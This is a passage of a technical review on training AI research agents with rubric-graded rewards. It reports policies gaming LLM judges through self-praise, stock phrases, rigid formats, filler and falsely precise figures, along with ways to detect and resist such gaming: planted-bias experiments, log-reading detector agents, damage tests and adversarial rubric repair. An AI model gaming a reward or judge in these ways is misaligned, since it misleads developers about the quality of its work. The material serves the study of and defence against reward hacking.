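Coverage alone is easy to game. An agent could give nine ranges from zero to a trillion dollars and one that is certain to be wrong, and its coverage would be exactly 90%. The interval score penalises this because it gets worse as ranges get wider.

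DeepResearch RewardBench and LongJudgeBench don't score numerical ranges separately from the rest of a report, so they don't show whether a judge would prefer a falsely precise range, such as 50–52, to a wider one, such as 40–60, that better reflects the uncertainty.

### When no true value will be available

A range forecast for a market in 2030 can't be checked against the actual figure during training. Some of these forecasts may never have an agreed figure, because analysts will still define the market differently after 2030. A judge therefore has to assess how the writer arrived at the range.

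It first needs to know what the range means. "Between $12 billion and $20 billion" might give the lowest and highest published forecasts, the writer's own 90% range, or the results of two scenarios. If it describes published forecasts, a judge with the sources can check both ends directly. The other two meanings require a calculation or an argument. Here is an invented calculation for two scenarios:

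| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Home batteries sold in 2030 | 2.0 million | 2.5 million |
| Average price | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Market size | $12 billion | $20 billion |

The judge can check whether the sales and price figures come from real sources that define the market in the same way. It can also check the method, which here is a simple multiplication.

The calculation also shows how much each factor adds to the low case: $4 billion for the higher price alone and $3 billion for the higher sales alone. A reader who expects prices to keep falling can therefore lower the estimate by a sensible amount, but would have no basis for doing so if the only explanation were "various market factors."

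An agent could still pass these checks by choosing $12–20 billion first and then looking for inputs that produce it. The multiplication would be correct, and each input might have a source.

A sound calculation doesn't establish the probability of the range either. If sales and prices vary independently, low sales and low prices are less likely to occur together than either is alone, so combining two 90% ranges gives a market range that should contain the true value more than 90% of the time. If cheaper batteries lead to higher sales, the low price should be paired with the high sales, and the range becomes $15–16 billion. The same four inputs can produce a range $8 billion wide or $1 billion wide, depending on an assumption about how prices and sales are related, which a report might never mention.

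A developer could partly make up for the missing true value by testing the agent on past years, for example by asking it to forecast 2024 figures for many markets from pages published before 2021. The developer could then calculate interval scores and coverage, at least for markets where analysts have since agreed on a figure. The main difficulty is that the model may remember the outcomes from its training data, which would make its ranges look better than they will for 2030.

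## Detecting gaming during training

Empty tables, unsupported figures and meaningless ranges raise the reward if the judge credits them, so the run looks successful to a developer who watches only the reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the reward was still rising about 200 steps after the panel's score peaked.

Detecting gaming requires a signal that training doesn't optimise. The signal can become less reliable if the developer adds it to the reward or keeps choosing whichever run scores best on it, because both favour policies that score well on it whether or not their reports are good.

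| Signal | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second judge with the same rubric | Stronger models mark hundreds of answers at each checkpoint | Rubric gaps, and errors that both judges make |
| Human audit | Many hours of skilled reading for a small sample | Shortcuts that nobody thought to look for |
| The policy's own probabilities | The policy writes and rescores about 3,000 answers per checkpoint, with no judge | Rubric gaps, and tasks the policy can't do even with the rubric |
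| Training logs | From under a cent to about $1.60 per run | Shortcuts that leave no visible pattern in the text |

A second judge can help detect gaming even if it is biased. As Yang and colleagues point out, a fixed bias raises or lowers all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make the gap between the two judges' scores grow. But a bias that both judges share can hide gaming if it favours something the policy is learning to produce. If both judges give longer reports higher scores, both scores rise as the reports get longer, and the gap stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges were less biased towards long answers but still had some bias. Asking a judge repeatedly added little when its errors were correlated.

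People mostly agree on whether a shortcut is present once they know what it is. Five members of Wang, Hao and colleagues' team labelled a particular shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant in each of 120 answers, without knowing when in training the policy had written them. All five gave the same label to 85 answers, and at least three agreed on every answer. But they already had a definition and examples of the shortcut. An auditor of an ordinary training run doesn't know whether to look for compliments, headings or generic caveats.

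### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. The self-internalization gap measures how far the policy's ordinary behaviour is from what it does when it can read the rubric. At each checkpoint, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Put a test question's rubric in the policy's instructions, tell it to follow the criteria without mentioning them, and sample ten answers.
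2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric still in view.
3. Take the rubric away and compute the same average for the same text, with only the question in view.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over all the answers to 300 questions.

In symbols, with $N$ questions and $K$ answers to each,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{question}}_{i,j} - \ell^{\text{rubric}}_{i,j}\right]$$

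where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $j$ to question $i$. The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view and finds them less natural without it. Its size is an estimate, per token, of the KL divergence between the two ways of answering.

Suppose a rubric item requires a report to explain what drives the range in a forecast of the home-battery market. With the rubric in its context, the policy writes a paragraph on subsidies and cell prices, with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token. Without the rubric, the same paragraph gets −0.8. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it ($e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$). If training teaches the policy to explain the range without the rubric, the paragraph becomes more probable and the gap moves towards zero. If the policy instead learns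 that the judge accepts "various market factors", the judge's score rises, but the paragraph on subsidies and cell prices needn't become more probable.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, but any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. This tells us less about the two runs with the strong judge, because the training judge's score also peaked near the end, at about the same time as the panel's. With the weak judge, the gap stalled or reversed in the middle of training while the training judge's score kept climbing.

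Larger policies gave similar results on medical questions with the weak judge. The gap and the panel's score peaked together for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, at steps 250 and 200 respectively. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak. Both losses are small, so the gap was more useful as a warning that the rising reward no longer reflected better answers.

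The gap stopped closing in the runs with the weak judge, even though answers grew more in those runs (4.1 times longer on medical questions, against 2.8 times with the strong judge). Answer length therefore probably does not explain why the gap closed, although longer answers could in principle close it, because a policy that has memorised a standard layout can easily predict the layout's tokens.

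### When the gap could mislead

The method assumes that the policy writes good answers when it can read the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this for the weak-judge runs by having the panel score answers written with the rubric at ten checkpoints. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 on medical questions and between 0.65 and 0.69 on science questions. Even the untrained model scored higher with the rubric than the trained policy ever did without it.

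Medical rubrics make this fairly easy, because many of their criteria contain the required fact. A model told to mention that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass only has to repeat it. But a criterion such as "Explains what drives the range" doesn't contain the explanation, so a weak policy that reads it may still write "various market factors". The gap would then close as the policy learned to write that phrase without reading the criterion, and a developer would see steady progress even though the answer was still bad.

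Search adds another difficulty, because an agent that can read the rubric will probably search for different things and base its report on pages it wouldn't otherwise have found. To score the report without the rubric, the developer must decide whether to keep those pages in the model's context. Keeping them hides any failure to search well, while removing them makes every fact from those pages look improbable. Mahmoud and colleagues tested only answers written from memory.

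The gap also can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, because its target is answers that follow the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the final policy's.

### Planting a known bias

It is hard to test any detector on an ordinary run, because nobody knows when gaming began or whether it happened at all. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment released in June 2026 in which the researchers choose the judge's bias themselves. The reward is

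$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

One judge gives the ordinary rubric score, $J_{\text{unbiased}}$. Another looks for a single planted feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not. The policy trains on $J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha b$, while the researchers track the two parts separately. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the feature was worth half as much as a perfect rubric score. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

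They planted four biases, one per run, in each of two tasks, instruction following and medical questions:

- **Lexical:** particular words, such as "empower" in the instruction-following run and a closing "feel free" in the medical one.
- **Tone:** blessings and warm, reassuring closing remarks.
- **Self-praise:** statements that the answer is good or does what the user asked.
- **Format:** a rigid structure, such as exactly three headed sections.

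They dated the onset of gaming with two measures, both smoothed over five steps. The first is the average difference between the biased and clean scores, which equals $\alpha$ times the share of answers that earn the bonus. The second is the share of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut, which a program detects by pattern matching. They paired each of three thresholds for the difference (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each of four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), and for each of the 12 pairs found the earliest step at which both measures reached their thresholds. The onset is the most common of these steps, and the range runs from the earliest to the latest.

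This onset marks when the policy starts to exploit the bias. The clean score can still be rising at that point, whereas a run counts as gaming only if the clean score stops rising. In the six runs that the researchers classed as gaming, the clean score leveled off or fell while the biased score climbed.

| Task | Planted bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
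| Instruction following | None | | | 33.3 |
| | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| | Tone | No gaming | | not given |
| Medical | None | | | 47.4 |
| | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| | Format | No gaming | | not given |

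The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench, which tests instruction following, and 42.8 on HealthBench, which tests medicine. Every policy that gamed its judge scored lower than the one trained without a planted bias. Self-praise lowered scores the most, even though that gaming started last. The medical policies with lexical and tone biases still scored slightly higher than the untrained model, but they lost most of the possible gain.

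A general benchmark could have been misleading. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the instruction-following policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also rewarded the habits the policy had learned.

### Why some biases are found sooner

The odds ratio in the table compares how often a shortcut appears in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any gaming. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones end with "feel free to ask", the ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9), or 2.25. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut is more common in good answers than in bad ones, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

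Gaming generally began later where the ratio was lower. A plausible reason is that GRPO, in its basic form, reinforces every token of a high-scoring answer. A closing phrase that often appears in good answers is therefore reinforced along with them, and the policy earns the bonus more often. Self-praise had a ratio of about 0.5, so the rubric score discouraged it and the bonus had to outweigh that effect. If this pattern holds for research reports, a policy would quickly learn to exploit a judge's bias toward tables or citations, since careful reports tend to have plenty of both.

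Six runs are little evidence for such a rule, and the ratio is noisy. For the format bias, it was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. How common a shortcut is at the start of training may matter as much as the ratio. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that gaming never emerged in two settings because the shortcuts were rare: instruction-following answers seldom end with a blessing, and medical answers seldom use the rigid format. GRPO can't reinforce a shortcut that none of the sampled answers contain. Longer training might still have produced gaming in those runs.

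Onset came earlier with a larger bonus. For the medical lexical bias, it came at step 133 with $\alpha$ at 0.3, step 91 at 0.5 and step 70 at 1.0. But the bonus hardly affected how fast the format spread afterwards. The format's prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at all three values of $\alpha$. The medical lexical bias spread much faster, rising from 20% to 60% in 18 steps with $\alpha$ at 0.5.

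The likely reason is that a 4-billion-parameter model often fails to produce a rigid structure. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it succeeded in 100% of attempts for the words, 98.7% for the tone, 95% for self-praise and only 66% for the format. A larger model would probably fail less often, so a demanding format is weak protection against a capable report writer.

### An agent that reads the logs

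Wang, Hao and colleagues also used these runs to test RHDA, a language-model agent that looks for gaming in training logs. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each step, but not the separate clean and biased scores. It can read samples, count words and phrases, run its own Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses.

In one trace from the medical lexical run, the agent sampled answers from across training and noticed that later ones tended to end with "feel free". It measured how common the phrase was at several steps, narrowed the search to the steps where it became frequent, and put the onset at step 91, which matches the reference value. An early version of the agent, built on a different model, looked mostly at the first and last checkpoints of another run. It recognised the gaming but dated the onset to step 631, when the shortcut was already obvious, instead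 of step 116, when it began.

The main baseline was Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same logs and various underlying models. The other was a simple monitor that reads three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, including the policy's reasoning, and can't compare steps or run code. These are their total errors over the six runs with gaming:

| Detector | Distance from onset (steps) | Distance outside the range (steps) | Runs missed | Cost per run |
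|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 | $0.05 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 | not given |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 | $0.46 |
| Simple monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 | under $0.01 |
| Simple monitor with scores | 300 (three runs) | 255 (three runs) | 3 | under $0.01 |

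RHDA was off by an average of 20 steps per run, and most of that error came from the format run, where the onset is vague. RHDA did better than Claude Code with the same Qwen model, which is the fairest test of the agent's design. But the totals depend heavily on single runs. For example, most of Haiku's error comes from dating the medical self-praise bias to step 158, about 300 steps too early.

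The simple monitor missed all three medical runs. "Feel free to ask" is a normal way to end a medical answer, and it looks suspicious only when nearly every answer late in training ends that way and few early ones do.

Finding when gaming began is also easier than finding its cause. In the medical case, RHDA with the larger open Qwen model placed the onset of self-praise within one step of the reference, but it mislabeled the shortcut as a "format template", so a developer who relied on that label would fix the wrong problem.

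A bigger gap in the evidence is that all six test runs contained gaming. The comparison left out the two runs without it, so RHDA's false alarm rate is unknown. Each test run also had only one planted bias, which left a recognisable pattern in the text. An agent that reads answers would find it harder to notice that a policy had begun to cite pages it never opened, or to leave out figures it couldn't support.

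### Damaging a report on purpose

A developer can test a judge more directly by damaging a finished report and marking it again. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tools for testing judges, combines edits that ought to change a mark with edits that shouldn't, such as paraphrasing or a new layout. The harmless edits matter because scores also move by chance. For a report on the home-battery market, the tests might look like this:

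| Edit | What an unchanged score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the figures among the table's cells | The judge or the rubric requires only that a table be there |
| Delete the table but keep the comparison in prose | The table added nothing that the rubric rewards |
| Swap the links of two citations | Nobody is checking the sources |
| Widen the forecast from $12–20 billion to $1–200 billion | Any range will do |
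| Paraphrase a paragraph | Nothing is wrong, since the score should stay the same |

A developer can't tell from an unchanged score alone whether the judge or the rubric is at fault, so they have to look at the marks for each criterion.

Published tests of this kind give mixed results. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to introduce one fault into each of 200 research reports, such as a wrong citation, an invented finding or a missing piece of evidence. Two annotators checked the edits. The best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, scored the intact report higher in only 47.5% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35.0%. Ties count as failures, so these figures don't show that the judges usually preferred the damaged report. Ties are still a problem in training, because GRPO can't discourage a fault that doesn't lower the score.

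The models judged better when they saw a small piece of the report at a time. With a set of general criteria, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. Judging the whole report worked better for faults such as drifting off topic, which are hard to notice in one passage.

Language models that review papers penalize wrong numbers particularly lightly. *PaperAnchor* (2026) altered figures in the text of research papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper, then asked language models for reviews. With five wrong numbers in a paper, more than 90% of each model's reviews quoted at least one of them, yet the scores barely fell. Deleting the same five numbers lowered scores slightly less than altering them.

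Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results in *RubricAtlas*, a benchmark built from Chinese financial research. When they deleted every passage in a report that answered a particular rubric question, the score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another, while scores for unrelated questions barely moved. Adding 40% more irrelevant or duplicated text produced no detectable gain, but with only 30 reports, the test could rule out only gains larger than about 3 points out of 100.

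*RubricAtlas* probably resists this padding because its judge first picks out the passages that answer each question and then marks only those. This first step removes irrelevant text but might keep text that is on topic and says nothing, which the benchmark didn't test. On-topic filler matters more for training, since a policy rewarded for satisfying criteria has little reason to add paragraphs on an unrelated industry. In the medical deletion test by Fan and Yoon, judges often kept giving credit when only general remarks on the topic remained.

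None of these studies widens a numerical range. The closest evidence on false precision is from *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tests rubrics before any training. Each question calls for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. One model writes a rubric, another reads it and writes an answer designed to score well, and a judge compares that answer with an honest one.

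One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, though the evidence included no trials on preventing infection and gave no such figure. One criterion in the generated rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", although a lack of trials does not show that the drug has no effect. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that no figure could be derived, scored 36.

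Across 150 such questions, the attack succeeded against 8% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini. These rates depend on the model used to judge whether an answer is dishonest. On a harder set of 45 questions, changing only that model's configuration raised the success rate for the same rubrics and answers from 33.3% to as much as 75.6%. The test is still an easy way to find individual bad criteria, because a person can read the winning answer and see what the rubric rewarded.

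The attacker can read the rubric, but a policy in training usually can't, so the policy may not learn a trick that works for the attacker. A judge that passes every test on early reports may also fail on later ones, after the policy has had hundreds of steps to learn to exploit its weaknesses. A developer should therefore repeat the damage tests on reports from several checkpoints. If shuffling the figures in a table lowers the score by three points at step 100 but doesn't lower it at step 400, while the reward has kept rising, either the judge has started ignoring the tables or the policy has learned to write tables whose contents don't matter.

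## Writing criteria that are harder to satisfy emptily

A damage test can show that a judge gives credit for a table regardless of the numbers in it, but somebody then has to write a better criterion. Training needs thousands of rubrics, so most attempts to improve criteria change how a model writes them instead of correcting them one at a time.

### Naming the fault

The most direct remedy is a criterion that penalises the trick itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (August 2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues found that in early runs their policy earned extra reward by praising the user's question and telling the reader how good its own answer was. They examined answers with unusually high rewards, grouped the tricks they found and wrote a rubric against them for later runs. In *AdvancedIF* (November 2025), He, Li and colleagues trained models to follow complicated instructions.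 Their policy also added verbose evaluations of its own answers, so they added criteria that penalise them.

The evidence for the effect is thin. Huang et al. report that later runs stayed stable for longer. He et al. report a gain of 6.7 percentage points on their own benchmark, but the gain is for their whole method, which also includes a specially trained judge.

Still, there is some reason to expect such criteria to work. When Ryu and colleagues added a general criterion against unnecessary material, it barely helped, probably because every sampled answer violated it. A criterion against self-praise is narrower. Only some answers contain self-praise, so the criterion gives GRPO a signal, and a judge can recognise it without knowing the subject. These criteria also came from real answers, whereas the pitfalls in *Rubrics as Rewards* were a model's guesses about what might go wrong, and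 they made no difference.

The drawback is that somebody has to notice each habit before anyone can write a criterion against it. A criterion against self-praise doesn't penalize generic caveats, and a policy that loses one easy source of reward may well find another.

### Starting from the evidence

A rubric writer usually starts from a question and works out what a good answer needs, sometimes with the help of a search, as in DR Tulu. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, reverse the order. They collect the evidence first and then write a question that the evidence can answer:

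1. A program picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and retrieves documents about it.
2. A model splits the topic into narrower questions, searches for each one and keeps those that the documents can answer. It repeats this up to three levels down. The result is a tree with about 39 end points, or leaves, on average.
3. The model picks about five leaves, merges their questions step by step into one research question, and writes criteria from their evidence.
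4. Another model checks the criteria against the question and the evidence, then keeps, repairs or discards the set.

Here is an invented example, with made-up figures. The topic is home batteries, and the model has picked three leaves:

| Question at the leaf | Evidence found | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What do the 2030 forecasts include? | One says $20 billion with installation, another $12 billion for hardware alone | States that only the $20 billion forecast includes installation |
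| What happens when a subsidy ends? | Sales in one country fell by a third the following year | Reports this fall and links it to the end of the subsidy |
| How fast are cell prices falling? | By about 10% a year since 2020 | Gives the rate and says how it affects the market's value |

The model might merge these into "How large will the home-battery market be in 2030, and why do forecasts disagree?" It could also add a criterion on reasoning, such as "Separates differences in definition from differences in expected sales". The policy receives only the question.

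A report that attributes the disagreement to "various market factors" would meet none of these criteria. The judge also needs less knowledge of its own, because each factual criterion comes with evidence. About 58% of DeepRubric's criteria are factual. The rest concern reasoning and have no evidence, so a judge could still accept a vague phrase as meeting them.

Zhu and colleagues trained an agent from Qwen3-8B, the same starting model as DR Tulu's, and compared the two. The scores are averages over ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench:

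| | DR Tulu at step 1,900 | DeepRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1,900 | 140 |
| Reports written during training | 486,400 | 71,680 |
| GPU hours of reinforcement learning | 9,700 | 750 |
| Average score | 68.2 | 68.3 |

They put the total cost at about $1,700, against at least $30,000 for DR Tulu. The thirteenfold reduction in GPU hours isn't all due to better rubrics, because their agent searched local copies of its sources instead of waiting for the live web, and the two projects used different chips. The number of reports is a fairer measure, and it was lower by a factor of 6.8.

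DR Tulu also kept improving after step 1,900. Shao and colleagues' scores for the finished agent, at step 4,000, average 69.8 on the same three benchmarks. Training the DeepRubric agent for twice as long on the same questions didn't help (68.1), but doubling the number of questions as well brought it to 69.4. So the method hasn't overtaken DR Tulu, but it comes close for far less money, which is a good result.

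To test whether the tree mattered, Zhu and colleagues kept the training questions and replaced the rubrics. After 75 steps, the average was 67.1 with the full method, 65.6 with tree-based criteria that no model had repaired, 64.8 with criteria written from the question alone, and 63.3 with criteria written after a search. The comparison is biased toward the tree because these questions, unlike those of real users, came from it. A rubric writer who sees only the question has to guess which five leaves it came from.

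Their other test bears more directly on empty reports. They took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each, such as names, dates and negations, with plausible errors. With tree-based criteria, the judge scored the original higher 93.9% of the time (counting a tie as half), compared with 86.8% with search-based criteria. The reports came from their own trained agent, so they probably contained many of the facts that tree-based criteria cover. Even so, halving the missed errors is a substantial improvement, and it came from the criteria alone, since the judge was the same.

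The method does little about the shortage of absence criteria. The model that writes the rubric may use negative weights to penalize repeating misleading material, but the checking model treats them as a problem. Removing them was the main reason for 8.2% of its repairs.

Specific criteria can also be too narrow. An agent that finds a better forecast than the two in the tree gets no credit for it. The Wikipedia copy dates from December 2018, so the approach suits settled facts better than a market that changes every quarter.

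Readers noticed only a small difference. Three evaluators compared the DeepRubric agent's reports with DR Tulu's on 30 questions without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the DeepRubric agent's on 12 questions and DR Tulu's on 8, and called the other 10 a tie. The margin was wider for factual support, at 15 to 7.

### Learning criteria from readers' choices

A specific, well-sourced criterion can still have nothing to do with what readers want. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used readers' choices to train the model that writes the rubrics. They collected 5,651 pairs of research reports. For each pair, at least three people with a master's degree or higher picked the better report, and the majority decided.

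The rubric writer, an open model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, was then trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote several rubrics for a question, and a judge used each one to score both reports. A rubric earned +1 if it gave the preferred report the higher score and −1 otherwise. A smaller part of the reward came from a language model's rating of the rubric, and badly formatted rubrics lost a point.

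On pairs held back from training, these are the shares in which each method picked the report that people preferred:

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 choosing without a rubric | 59.9% |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Rubric writer trained on a language model's opinion alone | 61.5% |
| Rubric writer trained on people's choices alone | 64.8% |
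| Rubric writer trained on both | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance, even though people wrote it. The pairs were hard, however, because Lv and colleagues had kept only the two best reports for each question. The advantage over GPT-5's rubrics is about five points on fewer than 600 test pairs, so it is probably real but not precisely measured.

There may be much more room for improvement than the paper suggests. It describes 71.4%, the rate at which two annotators agreed, as a practical ceiling, and concludes that its method has closed most of the gap. But the ceiling depends on why the annotators disagreed. If some pairs were clear and the rest were toss-ups, the limit would be 71.4%. If instead every annotator independently picked the better report 83% of the time, two annotators would still agree on about 71% of pairs, but a perfect rubric would match the majority vote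 on about 92%. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which case applies.

The rubrics made a bigger difference when used for training. Lv and colleagues trained the same research agent with each kind and tested it on DeepResearch Bench:

| Rubrics during training | Score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 41.8 |
| General, written by people | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 | 43.4 |
| Written by a model that imitated GPT-5's rubrics | 43.4 |
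| Written by the model trained on people's choices | 49.3 |

This is some of the best evidence that the wording of criteria matters for full research reports written with search. But a language model did the final scoring, and nobody checked whether people preferred the new reports.

The bigger weakness is that annotators' choices don't include their reasons. If people tend to pick reports with more headings, a rubric that rewards headings will match their choices and earn its +1. Annotators were told to consider usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the request. A reader can judge all of these without opening a source, so the rubric writer may have learned little about whether the citations support the claims.

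### Learning criteria from expert writing

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used published writing as the standard instead of asking people to choose. The researchers removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from good computer-science papers and asked GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 to write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged the originals against the replacements.

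Model judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote it and which judged. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for each section, the machine-written version scored higher every time.

This is partly because the rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so a model could score well by packing a summary of the whole paper into each section. The human authors lost points because they had deliberately left most of that out. Even a judge that applied these rubrics correctly would have trained a policy to write worse introductions.

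To correct this, Li and colleagues revised the instructions a model follows to write the rubrics. In each round, another model was given the current instructions and the examples where a machine-written section had beaten the expert's, and proposed changes that would favour the expert "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit stopped it from simply adding more requirements. After seven rounds with 52 sections from 13 papers, the average score on held-out papers had risen from 3.4 to 5.0 for expert sections and fallen from 7.6 to 2.7 for machine-written ones. The new rubrics rewarded sections that covered only what belonged in them, used carefully chosen details and were concise.

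Li and colleagues tested whether the rubrics detect good writing or only human authorship by comparing GPT-5.6 with human papers of different quality. The human papers led by 1.39 points when they were well written, 0.95 when average and 0.37 when poor. If the rubrics detected only human authorship, there would be no reason to expect the lead to grow with quality, so they seem to measure quality at least in part.

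They then trained Qwen3.5-27B against the new rubrics, looked for remaining differences from expert writing, wrote a second set of rubrics and trained again. A third set served only for testing. In these scores, expert writing is always 10:

| Writer | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on set 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on sets 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
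| Claude Opus 5.5, for comparison | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The second row shows that training on the first set raised the model above expert level on that set, but lowered its score on the second from 10.4 to 7.0 and did not improve it on the third. A developer who had only the first set would have concluded that the model wrote better than experts. Even rubrics built from expert writing can therefore leave large gaps for a policy to exploit.

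Another problem with the second set is that it rated eight of the ten models tested above the human experts, which is the mistake the method was supposed to fix. Li and colleagues had tuned it to the faults of one trained model, and it apparently didn't cover the faults of the others.

The rubric score for stories also didn't reflect differences in sentence length. Training raised the score from 2.8 to 8.2, but the model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. The trained model also used more semicolons than the human writers. When a program added a reward for matching human statistics of this kind, the average sentence fell to about 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. On Wikipedia sections, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9.

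Meta first announced the work in September 2026, and Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) counted just 38 human judgments behind it. All of them came from the researchers, who didn't know which model had written each text. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers, and by 19 to 1 on stories. These margins are too large to be luck, but the raters had designed the method and knew what it was meant to improve. They also didn't compare its output with the experts' originals or with a model trained on ordinary rubrics. Only the second comparison would show whether correcting the rubrics was worth the effort.

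The length limit probably helped too. Without one, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and scored higher for it.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Meta's researchers found the gaps in their first set of rubrics only after training a model on it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find such gaps beforehand by having a model play the part of a policy that games the rubric. Each round of their method, RubricArmor, goes as follows:

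1. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task. It also describes what is wrong with the answer.
2. The judge marks the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, who doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this fault and similar ones.
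5. The judge marks the bad answer again. If it now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change, the new rubric replaces the old one.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location. For the home-battery report, an attacker could explain a range by citing "various market factors", and the repaired rubric might require the writer to name at least two factors and state whether each raises or lowers the estimate.

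Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired chat answers in which one answer is known to be better. These are the average shares of pairs that each method ordered correctly:

| How a model wrote the rubric | Correct |
|---|---|
| Directly from the question | 70.1% |
| By recursive refinement | 72.1% |
| By comparing several good answers (ChasingTail) | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |
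| RubricArmor, but the attacker only describes possible faults | 71.7% |
| RubricArmor, but the attacker writes an answer without a deliberate fault | 72.8% |

The last two rows show that asking a model to criticise its own rubric is easy but achieved little. Most of the gain appeared only when the attacker had to produce a bad answer that actually got full marks. The rubrics hardly grew, going from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on average in one group of tests, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

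Recursive refinement, which Shen, Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2026, keeps splitting broad criteria into finer ones. In a comparison that weighted all criteria equally, it helped with mathematics and reasoning but lowered accuracy on safety questions from 89.9% to 80.9%. This may be because the best reply to a dangerous request is often a short refusal, which meets few detailed criteria.

They also trained three small models on 2,000 chat questions. The table shows how often each one beat a reference model on AlpacaEval, after a correction for length:

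| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | Best other method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

The advantage over the best alternative is small and nearly disappears for the strongest of the three models. Yang and colleagues fairly describe the results as indirect evidence that their rubrics reduce gaming. They didn't track the training reward against a reference judge, so nobody knows how much gaming occurred with either kind of rubric.

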